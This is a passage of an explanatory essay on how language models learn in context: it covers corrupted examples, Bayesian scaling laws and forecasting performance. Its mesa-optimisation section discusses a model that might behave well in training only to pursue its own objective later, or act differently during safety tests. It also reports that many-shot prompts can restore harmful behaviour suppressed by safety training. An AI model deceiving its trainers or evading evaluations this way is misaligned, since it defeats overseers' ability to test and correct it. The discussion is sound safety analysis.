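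If seven examples agree and one contradicts them, gradient fitting, Bayesian identification and a lookup that attends equally to every position would all keep the majority's answer. The delta rule could lose it, but only if the contradicting example came late. Jiao and colleagues found that the damage from a corrupted example depended on its position. A delta rule would explain this, but so would a lookup that attends more to some positions than others.

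They also asked a model to name the operator after three correct examples and one corrupted example. At the last layer, the model gave the correct operator a probability of 0.39 and the corrupted one 0.22, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. A vote in proportion to the examples would give 3 to 1, and the Bayesian learner in the eight-example calculation would give 81 to 1. The result looks more like a lookup with uneven attention than like Bayesian identification.

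Linear probes detected both rules in the middle layers. Jiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents two competing rules. But they had trained each probe to detect whether at least one example in the prompt followed a given rule, so the probes may show only that the model registered an example of each rule.

Their interventions are more informative. They looked for attention heads that attend heavily to one position and whose output changes sharply when the example there is corrupted. They also looked for later heads that contribute less to the correct rule under corruption. Removing five to ten heads of either kind raised accuracy on corrupted prompts by up to about 11% in relative terms, whereas removing random heads lowered it. In Qwen3-4B, however, the gain never exceeded 2%. The Qwen models also wrote out their reasoning before answering, so some of the errors may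 have come from that reasoning.

Wrong labels don't always do such damage. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) cites earlier work in which examples with corrupted labels still improved performance, which suggests that the examples helped the model identify a task it already knew. Wrong labels may therefore matter little when the task is familiar, but even one bad example can do serious damage when the examples are the only source of the rule. The inverse frequency effect in larger models, where surprising sentences change later choices more than predictable ones do, also suggests that an unexpected example can have more influence than its share of the prompt would imply.

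### How performance grows with the number of examples

Bayesian identification predicts a distinctive learning curve. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive the probability of a correct next example after n examples as

p(n) = Σₘ ρₘ Pₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σₘ ρₘ Pₘⁿ

Here ρₘ is the initial probability of task m, and Pₘ is the probability that task m gives to each example. Suppose the right task has an initial probability of 1% and gives each example a probability of 0.9, while the alternative gives it 0.1. Then p is 0.11 with no examples, rises to 0.17, 0.46, 0.80 and 0.89 after one, two, three and four, and can never exceed 0.9.

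In this case, making the right task a hundred times less probable at the start delays the rise by only about two examples, because each example multiplies the odds by nine. This is relevant to safety training, because Arora and colleagues found that instruction tuning had made harmful behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B less probable at the start than in the base model, but no harder to bring back with examples. If so, a developer who tests a model on short prompts may miss behaviour that appears on longer ones.

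Performance on real tasks often improves more gradually. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested language models on detecting illicit advertising. With two classes, accuracy levelled off at about 16 to 32 examples, whereas with many classes it was still rising at 128. *AdapShot* (2026) summarises similar findings for tasks with many labels. A lookup would explain this, because it can't retrieve a label that has no example in the prompt, but any learner needs more data to tell more classes apart.

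For tasks that require reasoning, similarity to the query is a worse guide to choosing examples. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 examples, with worked solutions for the mathematics problems. When models sorted bank customers' questions into categories, the examples most similar to the query worked better than the least similar. For geometry, number theory and detective stories, the most similar examples did worse than either the least similar or an unselected set. Two geometry problems may have similar wording but need different methods.

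Chung and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from the examples and don't just match patterns. When they replaced every worked solution with the same irrelevant one but kept the questions and answers, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry fell from 73.1% to 70.6% with 128 examples, and did not fall with 16. This is some evidence that the models use the solutions, but the effect is small. The similarity test also doesn't rule out lookup, because the researchers measured similarity with a separate model that saw only the questions, while the language model's own keys might encode the solution method.

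In their reasoning tasks, the effect of order grew with the number of examples, while in classification it stayed small. None of the four mechanisms, in its simple form, predicts this growth. With a step size of ½, for instance, the delta rule's sensitivity to order would level off after a handful of examples. With 64 examples, placing related problems next to each other and changing topic gradually raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on geometry from 75.4% to 80.8%. The benefit was much smaller with 128 examples.

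More examples of an unfamiliar rule don't help every model. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and gave models up to 512 examples. GPT-5 improved up to about 32 examples. The accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights stayed between 17% and 20%, roughly what it would score by using ordinary arithmetic. GPT-5 reasons in writing before it answers, so it may have succeeded by testing hypotheses step by step rather than through computation within a single forward pass.

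Even a learner that starts close to the Bayes predictor can fall behind it. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) trained small transformers to predict random combinations of sine and cosine waves. The transformers needed at most about 10% more examples than the Bayes predictor to reach a low level of accuracy, but about 45% more to reach the highest level they achieved.

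A small constant error is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the Bayes predictor's error after t examples is 1/√t and the network's error is always 0.02 higher. To reach an error of 0.2, the Bayes predictor needs 25 examples and the network about 31. To reach 0.1, the Bayes predictor needs 100 and the network about 156. Joo and Klabjan argue that the inefficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning, but their theorem assumes that the extra error never disappears. VSML, with its short horizon bias, also learns quickly at first and then falls behind. In both cases, a forecaster who saw good results with a few examples would overestimate performance with many.

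### Could the inner learner have its own objective?

Some AI safety researchers worry about mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a network that is itself an optimiser. The outer loop selects networks by their behaviour on the training tasks and does not directly choose what a network pursues internally. Suppose training rewards a robot for taking parcels to a depot that always has a lit sign. A robot that seeks depots and one that seeks lit signs will score equally well. If the sign later moves, the sign-seeking robot will skilfully take the parcels to the wrong place. A capable system with the wrong objective could do more harm than one that fails. If it understood its situation, it might behave well during training only so that it could pursue its objective later.

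When von Oswald and colleagues reported gradient descent inside trained transformers, some readers took this as confirming the first half of the argument. The forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* quotes a commenter, davidad, who called the result strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimisers exist in practice. The trained layer does reduce an error on tasks it has never seen, although no one wrote that procedure into its weights.

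The inner objective can differ from the outer one. The outer loop rewards accuracy on the query, while the inner gradient steps reduce the error on the examples. The two objectives agree when the labels are noiseless, but when they are noisy, a learner that fits every example exactly also fits the noise and predicts the query less well. Garg and colleagues' transformer did this when they tested it on noisy labels after training it without noise. This is a harmless case of a network continuing to do what worked in training after conditions have changed.

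Another commenter, nostalgebraist, objects that calling such a network an optimiser is "vacuous" unless it can adapt to a change of objective. Any program maximises some function, because one can always choose a function that is highest when the program does what it does. On this view, the transformer carries out one fixed computation that happens to equal a gradient step on squared error, and it has no general gradient descent procedure that could be given a different loss.

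The objection is right about the label, and Dherin and colleagues' theorem has a similar problem, since it counts any sequence of weight changes as descent on some series of losses. But the claim isn't empty if it specifies the loss in advance and predicts that the network will correct an altered estimate. A thermostat passes a similar test with its temperature, so passing isn't enough to raise concern about a network's goals.

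What the objective is about matters more for the safety argument. In the regression experiments, the objective is to fit a few numbers in the prompt, and the estimate is lost when the prompt ends. The network chooses no actions and carries no objective from one task to the next. In-context gradient descent on a fixed regression loss is therefore learned optimisation in a narrow sense, and very weak evidence that models develop lasting objectives of their own.

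If in-context learning were lookup rather than gradient-like updates, there would be no inner loss to differ from the outer one, at least in that part of the network. Researchers could also trace an answer to particular examples and remove their influence by deleting the slots that store them. But a model could still look up which kind of situation it is in and retrieve a different behaviour for each, including one for safety tests. Examples in a prompt could still bring back harmful behaviour that safety training had suppressed. An optimiser elsewhere in the network might also work by searching through plans, without using gradient descent. Gao and Gao's circuit explains how three models label short sentences, which has no bearing on whether those models have goals.

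### When answers are enough

Knowing a model's mechanism can help predict how a change will affect it. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) updated models with real gradient steps on a book as they read it. This lowered prediction loss by 5–8% in models with softmax attention, but by less than 1% in models where most layers have a built-in delta rule. One would expect the smaller gain if those layers already make similar updates. The comparison is imperfect because the two Qwen models of equal size also come from different releases.

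The extra gradient steps did not replace lookup in the context. On one retrieval test, a 27-billion-parameter model scored 87% with the whole document in context and 40% with only the last 2,000 tokens. After gradient steps on the whole document, it scored 38% with the same 2,000 tokens in context. Saka concludes that the updates capture style and vocabulary but don't store facts for later retrieval. An engineer can therefore predict that these updates won't make up for a short context.

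In many other cases, knowing the mechanism does not improve a forecast. If future prompts resemble those in a large test set, the accuracy measured on that set is the best forecast. A developer choosing between prompting and fine-tuning can try both on the questions that matter, as Lampinen and colleagues did.

Moderate extrapolation may not require knowing the mechanism either. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) fitted curves to test scores at contexts of up to 10,000 tokens and used the curves to predict scores at longer contexts. The prediction errors were 0.017 for arithmetic, 0.067 for common-sense reasoning and 0.006 for translation.

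Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian formula with three other formulas on small models trained on synthetic data. All four fitted the complete learning curves about equally well, with relative errors between 0.027 and 0.028. When fitted to only the first 5% of each curve and used to predict the rest, the Bayesian formula had an error of 0.049, and the next best, a power law, had an error of 0.062. The Bayesian formula's assumption about how the models learn therefore improved the long-range forecast, but applying it required only the models' outputs.

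When two mechanisms always give the same answers, as ridge regression and Bayesian averaging with a matching Gaussian prior do, someone who only needs to predict a network's answers doesn't need to know which one it uses.
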